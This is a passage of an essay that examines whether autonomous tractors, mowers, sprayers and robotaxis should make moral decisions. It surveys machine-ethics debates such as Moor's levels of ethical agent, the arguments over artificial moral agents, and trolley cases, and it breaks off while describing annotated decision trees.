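# Should autonomous machines make moral decisions in dangerous work such as farming and driving?

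## Which decisions made by tractors and cars are moral decisions?

Autonomous machines sense their surroundings and act on them without a person directing each action. They include driverless tractors, robot mowers, orchard sprayers and self-driving taxis, all of which are heavy or sharp enough to injure anyone in their way. Machine ethics is the academic field that studies whether and how to build moral reasoning into such machines. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the term to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. Most of the public attention has gone to self-driving cars, and little to farm machines. *Identifying key ethical debates for autonomous robots in agri-food* (Ryan, van der Burg and Bogaardt, 2021) reviewed the literature on robot ethics and found papers about agricultural robots only in its last round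 of searching, in late 2020.

A driverless mower is cutting a hay meadow in early summer when its heat sensor detects something warm in the tall grass ahead. It could be a fawn, a hare, a child, or a stone warmed by the sun. The mower can stop, slow down, steer round the spot, carry on cutting, or send the farmer a picture and wait for an answer.

Each of the mower's options has a drawback. Stopping protects any animal in the grass, but a fawn's instinct is to lie still, so the mower may wait a long time while the weather worsens. Steering around the spot leaves a patch of uncut grass, and somebody has to decide how wide that patch should be. Slowing down gives a hare time to escape but doesn't help a fawn. Calling the farmer works only if the farmer answers. Carrying on is fine only if the warm object is something like a stone.

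Tractor makers face the same problem. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a John Deere employee explains that a machine has to distinguish an object blowing across a field from an animal in its path, sometimes through dust or rain. A neural network (software that learns from examples) classifies what the cameras see and assesses whether the ground is safe to drive over within a fraction of a second. If it flags an obstacle, the operator is notified and can respond remotely.

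No sensor can be certain that an animal is in the mower's path, so the mower also needs a threshold for how likely an animal must be before it stops. If stopping always saves the animal, a threshold of 50% implies that a needless stop is as bad as a dead fawn, while a threshold of 1% implies that the death is 99 times worse. The engineer who chose the threshold may only have wanted to keep the mower from halting every few metres, but the choice is still a judgement about how much working time an animal's life is worth.

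A moral decision is a choice between actions that differ in whom they harm, endanger or wrong, whether or not the machine represents it that way. The mower's choice is a moral decision even though the mower has no concept of cruelty, because lacking that concept doesn't reduce the harm to the fawn. Many machine choices are not moral decisions, such as which end of an empty field to start from. Delegating a decision means leaving it to the machine, so that no person makes it at the moment of action. If a mower halts and waits for instructions, the farmer has delegated the decision to halt but still decides what the mower does next.

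### The choices that fields and roads present

Stopping for people and animals is the most familiar of these choices, and the one where tractors and cars differ most. A tractor working a field at jogging pace can usually stop and wait, and the worst result is lost time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, and may be hit from behind if it brakes hard for a dog.

Choices about speed and passing distance are also moral decisions. When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room for the cyclist means leaving less room between the car and oncoming traffic. Nearly every such pass ends with nobody hurt, but the car's settings determine the risk distribution, meaning how a machine's ordinary behaviour divides the chance of injury among the people and animals around it. Farm machines also distribute risk when they share space with people or animals. Ryan and colleagues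 mention robots that pick fruit next to human workers and robots that clear manure among the animals in a barn.

Spraying has no close counterpart on the road, because the harm comes from chemicals drifting on the wind towards a footpath or a stream, rather than from a collision. An orchard vehicle called HammerHead, at work near Faenza in Italy, stops spraying when the wind becomes unsuitable, according to *Ne mazot ne de sürücü gerekiyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. How much wind is too much surely depends on who is standing downwind, which a wind gauge cannot measure. Sparrow and Howard (2020), in *Robots in Agriculture*, worry that once no human takes part in the spraying, farms might turn to stronger and perhaps more dangerous pesticides, or spray more because spraying has become cheaper. With no driver at risk of breathing in the chemicals, farms have one less reason to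 limit their use.

The best-known case is unavoidable harm, where every available action harms someone. It comes from the trolley problem, British philosopher Philippa Foot's thought experiment about whether one may sacrifice one person to save several. In the version for cars, the vehicle cannot stop in time and must hit one group of pedestrians or another. Farms offer few real examples because a tractor can usually brake. Ryan and colleagues imagine a self-driving tractor that mistakes a rock for a dog, swerves, and kills a farmer. That death is avoidable, since it results from a perception error and from software that swerved when it could presumably have stopped.

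### Moor's four levels of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the American philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four levels by how they are involved in moral decisions. Much of the later literature uses these levels.

An **ethical impact agent** is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. A robotaxi that lets a blind passenger travel alone is also an ethical impact agent, as is a tractor that crushes a lark's nest while following its satellite-guided path.

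An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. Moor points to aircraft alarms that warn of nearby ground and to cash machines that check the balance before paying out. The orchard sprayer with its wind limit is also an implicit ethical agent, as is any car that brakes automatically for a pedestrian. Neither contains any representation of why injury is bad. Moor says that vice can be built in too, as when a virus makes a computer send spam. A farm example might be a sprayer that somebody has set to ignore the wind.

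An **explicit ethical agent** can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A mower of this kind would represent the fawn's life and the farmer's need to get the hay in before the rain as competing considerations, and choose between them on some principle. A car would do the same with the risk to a cyclist and the risk to its passengers. When Moor wrote, he considered sophisticated machines of this kind futuristic.

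A **full ethical agent** makes ethical judgements too, but has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will as well. Normal adult humans, including farmers and taxi drivers, are the standard example. Moor left open whether a machine could ever be one.

The boundaries are less sharp than the list suggests. In an earlier paper, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. For example, a mower might at first stop for anything warm. Its designers could then add an exception for objects smaller than a mouse, then a rule for what to do when stopping would leave the machine across a public path, then a ranking of people above livestock and livestock above wildlife. Nobody could say exactly which addition made the software start weighing things.

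In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) objects to the whole scheme because he thinks the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. He may be right that they should not be called agents, but the mower's choice is still a moral decision under the definition above, which concerns who gets hurt, not whether the mower is an agent.

Moor briefly draws a distinction that is more useful in practice, between whether a machine is competent to make a decision and whether people should let it. A robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. In other cases, people might have good reason to let the machine decide. Moor thought that a robot might distribute aid after a hurricane more fairly than the officials who bungled the relief effort after Katrina.

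### Being in a situation and being given a role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a related point against machine ethicists who think moral machines are inevitable. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, for example, argues that any ordinary situation can become morally charged, since whatever a robot does or fails to do may harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that being in a morally charged situation differs from being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly could hurt the frail people around it, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. They add that if the possibility of harm alone called for moral reasoning, kettles and alarm clocks would need it too.

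Their other example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether someone may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on this estimate, but Corti only passes it to the person handling the call, who makes the decision and is responsible for it.

A mower that stops, sends the farmer a heat image and waits is in a morally charged situation, like Corti, but the farmer keeps the moral role. A mower that weighs the likelihood of a fawn against the cost of a delay and then drives on has been given part of that role, whatever its makers call the feature. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably treat a mower that stops for everything warm as a safety device with no moral role, like the guard on a lawnmower blade or the sensor on a lift door.

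The distinction is good, but it is easier to apply in a meadow than in traffic. Corti can leave the decision to a human because the human has time to make it. When a child runs in front of a robotaxi, there is no time to ask anyone, so a company that sends the car out without a driver has delegated the decision to it, intentionally or not. Whether the car needs moral reasoning is a separate question that machine ethicists and their critics dispute.

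### Does only the designer decide?

Some people will say that in all of these cases the designer made the decision months earlier, and the machine just carries it out.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn replies with the example of game-playing programs. A chess program beats its programmers, so they cannot have worked out all its moves beforehand. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated some of the world's best players of the board game Go, trained on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. Misselhorn argues that programmers give such a system procedures for making decisions but cannot anticipate every decision it makes. She thinks this lack of prediction and control is reason enough to call the system an artificial agent.

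Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also use AlphaGo, and draw a different lesson from it. They grant that its designers may have no idea which move it will make next, but say this doesn't matter because Go is a closed context in which a surprising move hurts nobody. Their remedy for unpredictable machines is to restrict where they work. A fenced and mapped field is a partly closed context, though deer can still get in, while a city street is almost entirely open.

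The strength of the objection depends on the software. If the mower follows a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions that an engineer wrote in advance, then the engineer foresaw this kind of case and the objection is close to right. The objection is much weaker if the mower uses a neural network like the one described in the TechRadar article, because nobody wrote a rule that classifies this particular fawn as a stone. The designers set the policy by choosing the training images and the threshold for stopping, but no person decided what would happen in this case. Misselhorn's argument establishes this, but I think most of her critics would agree that it doesn't establish much more, since an outcome can be unpredictable without involving moral judgement, as with a coin toss.

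The objection also leaves out the farmer, who chose to mow that meadow that week, perhaps at night. Sparrow and Howard argue that the balance of risks and benefits depends on how people use robots, and that people remain responsible for the results.

### How much moral competence a farm robot needs

Ryan and colleagues doubt that farm work requires much moral competence from robots. They draw on a principle from the machine ethics literature that the ethical competence a robot needs depends on how intelligent it is and where it works. Agricultural robots plant seeds, harvest grain, test soil nutrients and water plants. These tasks take intelligence, but they don't require the same moral competence as dealing directly with people or making decisions for them. The researchers think this probably explains why hardly anyone had discussed which ethical theory a farm robot should follow.

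Their claim fits a seed drill in an empty field, but it fits a mower or a sprayer much less well. In the same paper, they warn that farm robots can injure or kill people, damage animals and buildings, leak toxic material and pollute land beyond the farm. They also cite a manager at a large European agribusiness who considered the damage a malfunctioning robot could do in a day nearly negligible. That may be true of the manager's robot. The moral demands are low on most farms because the machine is slow, the place is fairly empty, and stopping does little harm, but each of these conditions fails for some of the jobs a farmer might hand over.

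Ryan and colleagues expect farm robots to become more autonomous, because more autonomy may make them more productive. They suggest that it may then be worth thinking about the morality of the robots' decisions.

### What is already at work

In 2020 Sparrow and Howard wrote that autonomous field robots had little presence in farming. Small commercial fleets now exist. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reports that U.S. Sugar, a Florida producer, runs five driverless John Deere tractors around the clock to prepare and cultivate sugarcane land. One operator in a central command station oversees several vehicles at once. The company calls this the largest commercial use of autonomous tractors in the American sugar industry and expects to extend the technology across its 255,000 acres over the next decade.

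On a smaller farm in Kentucky, Quint Pottinger became the first farmer in the United States to plant an entire crop autonomously, covering 2,000 acres in spring 2026 (Morgan, 2026, *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*). He checked the cameras and started the tractor by 6 a.m., and it planted corn until around midnight. He still harvests with a driver in the combine. His tractor drives itself using a retrofit kit, and the manufacturer Agco now has one too, for simple tillage jobs (Mark, 2026, *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*). In Italy, ten of the driverless orchard vehicles are in use across six regions, and current rules require an operator to supervise them, Sözcü reports.

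People in the industry disagree about how fast autonomous farm machinery will spread. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* summarises a study by the technology firm Hexagon, which expects hybrid machines to come first. The farmer would drive the tractor to the field and then switch it over to work alone. One contributor thinks mostly autonomous machinery could reach dealerships in five to ten years, while another thinks fully autonomous farms are several decades away.

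Robotaxis are far more numerous. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. It operates in 15 American metropolitan areas and completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to company figures in UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. At that volume, a software change that moves the cars ten centimetres closer to cyclists would alter the risk on half a million trips within a week. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had travelled over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, counting only five of those areas.

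Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi operator and competes with WeRide and Pony.ai, among others, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Its vehicles drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had passed 390 million in total by the end of October, according to *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese report on Baidu's results (杨, 2026). Baidu counts 30 cities in Apollo Go's footprint, including some, such as London, where the cars are still being tested.

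## Should the machine weigh moral considerations, or only be built to be safe?

Machine ethicists mostly aim to build what Moor called explicit ethical agents. Such a machine is an artificial moral agent if it acts on its own moral reasoning without real-time human input. The field's main dispute is whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, or whether tractors and cars need only good safety features.

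Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think safety features are enough. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer them point by point and conclude that some machines, including self-driving cars, should eventually become artificial moral agents. Few other authors take such firm positions. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024: one advocated such agents (Formosa and Ryan's), two opposed them and seven took neither side. Everyone in the dispute wants machines to be safe, and nobody thinks simple household appliances need moral reasoning.

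### Guards, sensors and fences

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins start with ordinary machines that can hurt people. A lift door has a sensor that keeps it from closing on anyone, a lawn mower has a guard around its blades, and a cooker has a light that warns of a hot hob. When such features aren't enough, people limit where they use the machine. For example, they don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Machine ethicists, they say, are the first to propose moral reasoning as the answer to a safety problem. If an artificial moral agent is only a safer machine, calling it "moral" only adds the false impression that it cares about anyone.

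The obstacle detection on a driverless tractor is a more elaborate version of the lift-door sensor, so the argument fits current farm machinery quite well. The comparison is weaker for false alarms. A lift door that reopens needlessly delays its passengers by a few seconds, so engineers can make it reopen for almost anything. A mower's false alarms are expensive, so someone has to set its threshold for stopping, and the instruction to "make it safe" doesn't specify what that threshold should be. But the designer can choose it in advance without giving the mower any moral reasoning.

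Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend a restricted setting for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan describe and criticise. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it can't hit anyone the way a humanoid robot at a sink might. Robbins considers an AI system enveloped when people know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. To be enveloped, a self-driving car would need separate zones with no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians, and with road signs it could read in any weather.

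Formosa and Ryan reply that this could make people less safe overall, because everyone outside the zones would still face human drivers, who they expect to be more dangerous. Hard choices would also remain inside the zones, where one car could break down in front of another or an animal could get through the barrier.

Both points are much weaker on a farm. A field is already close to an envelope, and the farmer loses nothing by keeping strangers out. Where a public footpath crosses the field, the farmer can run the machine only when someone is there to watch the path. But a taxi that may only go where there are no pedestrians is of little use. Robotaxi companies restrict their cars to mapped areas, but those areas are full of people.

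### Three cases where safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of cases where a safe machine may not be good enough: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with some other value. They add that the machine needs moral judgement of its own only if leaving the judgement to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or inappropriate for some other reason.

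Their example of harmful inaction is a robot that would never push you into a river but wouldn't try to save you if you fell in. Suppose a driverless tractor's cameras pick up a farm worker lying under an overturned quad bike, 20 metres to one side of its path. A tractor built only to be safe would drive past, because nothing is in its way. A better tractor would stop and call the farmer. It would need only one more rule, to stop and raise the alarm whenever someone is lying still on the ground, and a false alarm would waste only a few minutes.

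A robotaxi that passes an injured cyclist could raise the alarm in the same way. It is harder to say whether the car should stop across the lane to shield the cyclist from traffic, because that would endanger its passenger, and a remote operator might take too long to answer.

Formosa and Ryan's case centres on that kind of conflict. They argue that being safe cannot settle whether a car should carry on and kill several people or swerve and kill one, because the choice depends on whose safety matters more. They discuss experiments by the roboticist Alan Winfield in which a virtual guard robot tried to stop others from falling into a hole and could not save them all. Critics said the guard needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan reply that greater capability makes such situations less common but never eliminates them.

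A tractor would seldom have to choose which person to endanger. It could happen on a wet slope with a loaded trailer, where braking hard might swing the trailer towards one worker and braking gently would endanger another. The farmer can prevent this by keeping people off the slope while the machine is on it. Cars face a mild form of the same conflict whenever they overtake a cyclist.

In the third kind of case, safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a person's right to decide for themselves. Formosa and Ryan's example is a patient who refuses medicine. A robot designed only for safety might insist, while EthEl, a prototype by the machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson, weighs the possible harm against respect for the patient's choice.

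Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a case in which a woman has been drinking at home with her partner. He becomes violent and she runs to her car, but a built-in breathalyser stops the engine from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to tell a good machine from a bad one, since letting her drive might save her life or kill two other people. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary breathalyser stops her from driving whatever is happening in the house, and they doubt that this is better than a machine that at least tries to judge what is right.

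The machine ethicist Adam Poulsen favours the simple device. He writes that he would never make a breathalyser a moral agent, because its job is to protect everyone and any dilemma it tried to resolve could end in harm either way. His argument appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight machine ethicists and commentators reply separately to van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

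A robotaxi could face a similar problem when no alcohol is involved. A passenger begs the car to leave while a man who has been threatening her stands in front of it. A car that never moves towards a pedestrian leaves her trapped, whereas a human driver might back away or creep forward. In a less urgent case on a farm, a farmer orders a sprayer to continue in wind above its limit because blight may ruin the potatoes by the weekend. The farmer has time to ring the neighbours or wait for the wind to drop in the evening.

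### Who has to do the weighing?

Somebody has to weigh one consideration against another in each of these examples, but that doesn't mean the machine has to. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks a self-driving car should handle trolley-type dilemmas as an implicit ethical agent. Its designers would follow whatever the law forbids or demands, and the car would reason only about the facts. Rosas compares such a car to a cash dispenser, which follows rules of the form "if the facts are these, do this". The programmers have moral principles in mind when they write the rules, but the program doesn't contain those principles.

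An example from Formosa and Ryan shows that a machine that weighs moral considerations may differ little from one built only to be safe. They imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, when a crash is inevitable, swerves into the lane with fewer people because this maximises happiness. They class it as a very simple artificial moral agent and think engineers could probably build one now. A car that always brakes in its own lane handles the same conflict with a different rule, but nobody would call it a moral agent.

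The case for building moral reasoning into the machine is therefore strongest when situations vary too much for designers to decide in advance what it should do, and develop too quickly for a person to decide at the time. Farm work rarely requires such quick decisions. City driving sometimes meets both conditions, although the passenger with the man at the bonnet probably has time to speak to a remote operator.

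Formosa and Ryan also argue that a driver who must suddenly choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, since no human can think the choice through in a fraction of a second. A computer may have time to weigh moral considerations, and they think it is better to do so before a life-and-death decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would ask by what standard the computer's answer is better. If a car drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car, plenty of people will think it did wrong. Extra time to deliberate helps less when people don't agree on the right answer. After watching one of his own robots face an evenly balanced dilemma, Winfield similarly concluded that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve such dilemmas better than people.

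Poulsen instead ranks the two approaches. A machine should be safe by design first, and any moral decisions it makes should never override the safety features. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, out of respect for the user's independence, but locks the controls if the user is about to hit someone. A tractor could likewise obey a farmer who told it to drive faster or closer to the hedge, until a person came within a set distance. The ranking works well wherever the machine has a safe default, which for a tractor is usually to stop. But stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, so putting safety first doesn't settle what the car should do.

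### Should companies sell moral machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling robots that are said to have ethical reasoning skills, though academic research could continue. They see no critical function that such skills would add to a robot, and they want to protect users and bystanders until machine ethicists give better reasons for building these machines.

Winfield calls the proposal premature. When he wrote in 2019, the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes with very limited abilities. But he shares some of the worry. He is sceptical about releasing such machines at all, and would want public consultation first and stricter regulation than for other robots. In one project, he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. This matters for vehicles because a company with thousands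 of cars running the same software could spread a malicious change to all of them.

Another objection is that the moratorium is paternalistic, because it would prevent people from buying a machine even if they understood exactly what it could and couldn't do. If the problem is that companies mislead customers by calling a machine "moral", governments can regulate the advertising without banning the product. The breathalyser doesn't support a ban either, since ordinary ignition locks already put people in the same predicament and few would outlaw them for it. The paternalism objection is stronger for a care robot that somebody chooses for their own home than for a tractor or a car, because most of the people a car might hit didn't buy it.

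Misselhorn thinks a moratorium is at least reasonable while the main objections lack good answers, but she points out two loopholes. Companies often keep their algorithms secret, so a car could be an artificial moral agent without anyone selling it as one. A technical setting can also contain a moral decision, for example if a car protects its passengers in a way that shifts risk onto cyclists and pedestrians. For driving, these loopholes are probably the most serious problem with the proposal. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its car contains no ethical reasoning and still have decided whom the car endangers when it chose the settings for braking and lane position.

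The philosopher Fabio Fossa, who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, argues that the task determines whether a machine takes on a moral role. If driving requires moral agency from a human, then a machine that takes over the whole task takes over the moral part too. Society can then forbid self-driving cars, build them with no moral sensitivity, or build them to respect moral constraints. Fossa prefers to explore the last option. He says a machine that froze whenever a moral question came up wouldn't really be autonomous and would lose its appeal.

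Fossa is right about taxis, but farmers already buy tractors that halt and wait for instructions, which is close to what the freezing machine does. Such a tractor is still useful if it works unaided for most of the night.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, take the option of a ban more seriously. They say nothing forces humans to release machines that must decide alone, and that laws could require a person to be involved. As evidence, they noted that Uber and Lyft had sold their self-driving businesses and that the technology was by then expected to take 30 years. Waymo's robotaxis have since made that estimate look badly wrong, but governments can still decide whether and where to allow them.

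Susan and Michael Anderson believe a machine should not function autonomously in a domain where it might face choices on which there is no ethical consensus. Taken literally, that would keep robotaxis off the road until there is consensus on dilemmas like the trolley problem. Formosa and Ryan object that humans constantly make moral decisions without consensus, and that self-driving cars could save thousands of lives a year. Agreement is easier to reach for tractors, because hardly anyone disputes that they should stop for a person. For cars, the Andersons' test depends heavily on how much weight to give a few contested emergencies.

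### Are unavoidable-harm cases too rare to matter?

Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated both public and academic discussion. Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers who have written on the subject disagree about whether the trolley problem helps with that task.

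*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) defines a trolley case as one in which a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can still choose who suffers the harm, and the outcome of each choice is certain. Himmelreich lists four objections Noah Goodall had made to using such cases for self-driving cars. Real drivers usually have more than two options, they are uncertain about the outcome of each option, they are uncertain about their surroundings, and trolley cases are rare.

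Himmelreich agrees with Goodall about uncertainty but rejects the argument from rarity. He says that even rare situations will occur if cars drive for long enough, and that engineers have to program a response to unavoidable collisions whether or not one ever happens. *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, a Freewheeling blog post, estimates that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide and a trolley case arises once every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 cases a year. The rate is illustrative, since nobody has measured it. At that rate, Waymo's first 270 million driverless miles would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one case. A robotaxi company might therefore see little urgency in the problem, while a government planning for a whole country's traffic might see more.

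Himmelreich's own objection is that the defining features of a trolley case may be incompatible. If a crash is unavoidable because the car's systems have failed, the car probably can't steer towards a chosen victim either. If the car works properly and is going slowly, it may have time to choose, but the harms are unequal because a pedestrian might die while a passenger behind an airbag might only be hurt. If it is going fast enough to kill the passenger too, it may not have the time or room to do anything useful.

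Rough arithmetic supports Himmelreich. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops from 50 km/h in about 12 metres, ignoring any delay in the software. If a pedestrian steps out further ahead than that, the car can stop and nobody needs to choose a victim. If the pedestrian is closer, the car would reach them at full speed in less than a second, and in that time it has to recognise the danger, compare its options and move sideways. Such cases are possible, but only within a narrow range of distances. For a tractor at 10 km/h, braking half as hard, the stopping distance is about one metre. Himmelreich says only that the features "might be inconsistent", because whether they are depends on engineering facts that a philosopher can't settle.

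He also thinks trolley cases lead to the wrong kind of answer, which is one person's judgment of what is right. A society whose members disagree needs a fair way to settle on a common policy. Even an answer everyone accepted would have limited use, because a principle for choosing between certain deaths may be little help in choosing between a 2% and a 3% risk of injury.

Himmelreich would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. Human drivers slow down intuitively, but a car's software needs precise instructions, which depend on the traffic behind and on how likely someone is to step out. He also stresses that one setting governs every car with the same software. Engineers can't avoid the problem by training the car to copy human drivers, because studies have found that drivers discriminate by age, race and income when deciding whether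 to give way.

Another problem is that American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer could reduce its expected payouts by making its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Trolley cases would not have revealed this problem, which could affect pedestrians every day.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including what he calls the Not Going to Happen Argument and the Moral Difference Argument. In showing where the four go wrong, he develops an account of how trolley cases can inform the ethics of automated vehicles.

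In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) grants that in the trolley problem one should divert the trolley to kill one person instead of five. He still concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. If he is right, thinking about trolley cases leads to a simple rule that engineers can write in advance, so the car doesn't have to reason about such cases itself.

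The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In a popular article, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction", but his paper concludes more cautiously that people shouldn't overstate the importance of such situations compared with everyday driving. The paper's conclusion seems right for cars, which can harm many more people through everyday driving than through rare dilemmas, and even more clearly right for farm machines.

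### Acting for the right reasons

Another objection is that a machine can't act out of concern for anyone, so it would earn no moral credit even if it always did the right thing. On this view, it is at best like the shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's example, who charges everyone a fair price only because cheating would be bad for business.

Sison and Redín use Aristotle's ethics to argue that a machine can select the means to a goal but can't choose the goal, which humans wrote into its algorithm. They find it odd to call a cash dispenser honest for paying out the correct amount, since it can't act otherwise. They think the same is true of a more sophisticated machine, because the fact that its algorithm expresses ethical rules instead of mechanical ones is "purely accidental" and doesn't turn rule-following into ethical behaviour. They also hold that moral agency covers a whole life, so skill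 in a single domain such as driving cannot amount to it. Reiter and colleagues summarise a related point from the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, who says that machines do not care about human lives and only decide as if they did.

Few machine ethicists would deny that robots have no intentions. Winfield accepts this in his reply, along with the claim that the intention behind an act is what makes it ethical. He describes a pedestrian who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. If a robot did the same, he argues, the good intention would belong to its designers, and the robot would carry it out. A car that brakes for a child does so because engineers wanted children to survive, which is surely a right reason.

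The reply is most convincing for behaviour that the designers foresaw, and less so when a neural network does something that none of them intended or expected. Even so, the objection shows only that people shouldn't praise the car, which doesn't harm the child in the road or mean that the car should behave differently.

A comparison with human drivers also weakens the objection. If Formosa and Ryan are right that drivers in an emergency act on instinct, the human doesn't weigh reasons in that moment either, so replacing that reflex with a computer loses little of moral value.

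A farmer who gets down from the tractor to look for a fawn has time to think and may act out of real concern for the animal. If acting for the right reasons matters in itself, we lose more by handing this decision to a machine than by handing over an emergency stop. But the fawn's interest in surviving still seems more important than the farmer's motives, at least if the machine is better at finding fawns.

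### Braking for people without ranking them

Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist, takes a position between the two camps. He builds moral machines for research, including a chatbot designed to respond well to users' problems and another that lies systematically. But in Teachtoday's interview *The moral of the machine*, he says that a self-driving car "should not decide" when human lives are at stake. He opposes letting it count potential victims or judge them by age, sex or health. He thinks it should brake automatically for a person on the road and wants emergency braking in as many cars and lorries as possible, but beyond that he advises restraint.

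Bendel also says in the interview that autonomous cars belong on motorways because city traffic, where drivers communicate by waving, winking and smiling, is too difficult for them. Robotaxis now carry passengers through city traffic every day, so he was too pessimistic about the technology. His moral advice doesn't depend on that forecast, since a car can follow it on any road by treating every person in its path the same way.

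His objection is about ranking people, so it does not rule out machines making decisions about animals. Researchers have already tried to give a robot vacuum cleaner an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account, so that it might spare a ladybird on the carpet. Bendel's own method for teaching machines such rules is an annotated decision tree. The machine works through questions, such as how big something is and how far away, and the designer notes beside each question why it matters morally. A mower could use such a tree to decide whether to stop, slow down or steer around a hare.

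A mower's heat sensor may not distinguish a fawn from a small child lying in a meadow. If the mower is allowed to weigh an animal's life against lost time but must always stop for a person, it has to treat any warm shape that could be a child as a child. It can therefore weigh an animal's life only when it can reliably tell that the animal is not a person. On a farm, this uncertainty usually causes only some delay.

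Braking without ranking anyone still affects who gets hurt, since the people in front of the car remain in danger and those in the car behind may be too. Formosa and Ryan could fairly reply that a brake-only rule will sometimes kill several people when swerving would have killed one. But under this rule, the car never targets a bystander because of who they are or how many others might survive. How much this advantage matters depends partly on how often swerving would save lives. The narrow range of distances at which a car is too close to stop but can still swerve without losing control suggests that this is rare.

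Misselhorn ends her discussion of the controversy with three guidelines: moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it, artificial systems should not make life-and-death decisions about humans, and humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense. She sees useful roles for artificial moral agents within these limits, such as a care system that learns how its user wants to balance privacy against health risks.

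She is warier of self-driving cars. She argues that to optimise the outcome of accidents, engineers would probably have to specify cost functions, formulas that assign a value to each possible injury and so determine who gets hurt. She compares this to programming a weapon, because the formula would define legitimate targets for an unavoidable collision. She says society should consider autonomous driving carefully in light of the guidelines, but doesn't call for a ban.

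Read strictly, the guideline on life and death would prohibit nearly all driving by machines, because even the choice of how fast to approach a crossing affects whether somebody lives. A narrower reading prohibits a machine from selecting its victims, which Bendel also rules out, but permits it to brake for everyone. A tractor that stops for people easily satisfies the narrower reading. A car can too, provided that its rules for speed and passing distance give every cyclist the same protection.

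## How is a moral choice written into a machine, and who sets its priorities?

Even a car that brakes for everyone and a mower that stops for anything warm need instructions about what counts as an obstacle and how likely an obstacle must be before the machine reacts. Engineers can write these instructions as a series of yes-or-no questions, a numerical threshold, or a formula that compares the risks of different routes. In each case, somebody has to choose the categories and the numbers.

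A machine can also learn moral preferences from examples. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program by Susan and Michael Anderson that works out a rule from pairs of actions in which one is more ethical. Charisi and colleagues think rules written in advance suit limited settings where designers can predict the situations, partly because engineers can then check the system before anyone uses it.

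### A decision tree for a car

In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel explains how to write the questions. The designer names the machine, its task and its goal, lists the actions it can take, and then works out the yes-or-no questions that lead to each action. Beside the questions, the designer notes moral reasons as well as reasons of cost and operating safety. Bendel suggests 10 to 20 questions, about as many as fit on a screen.

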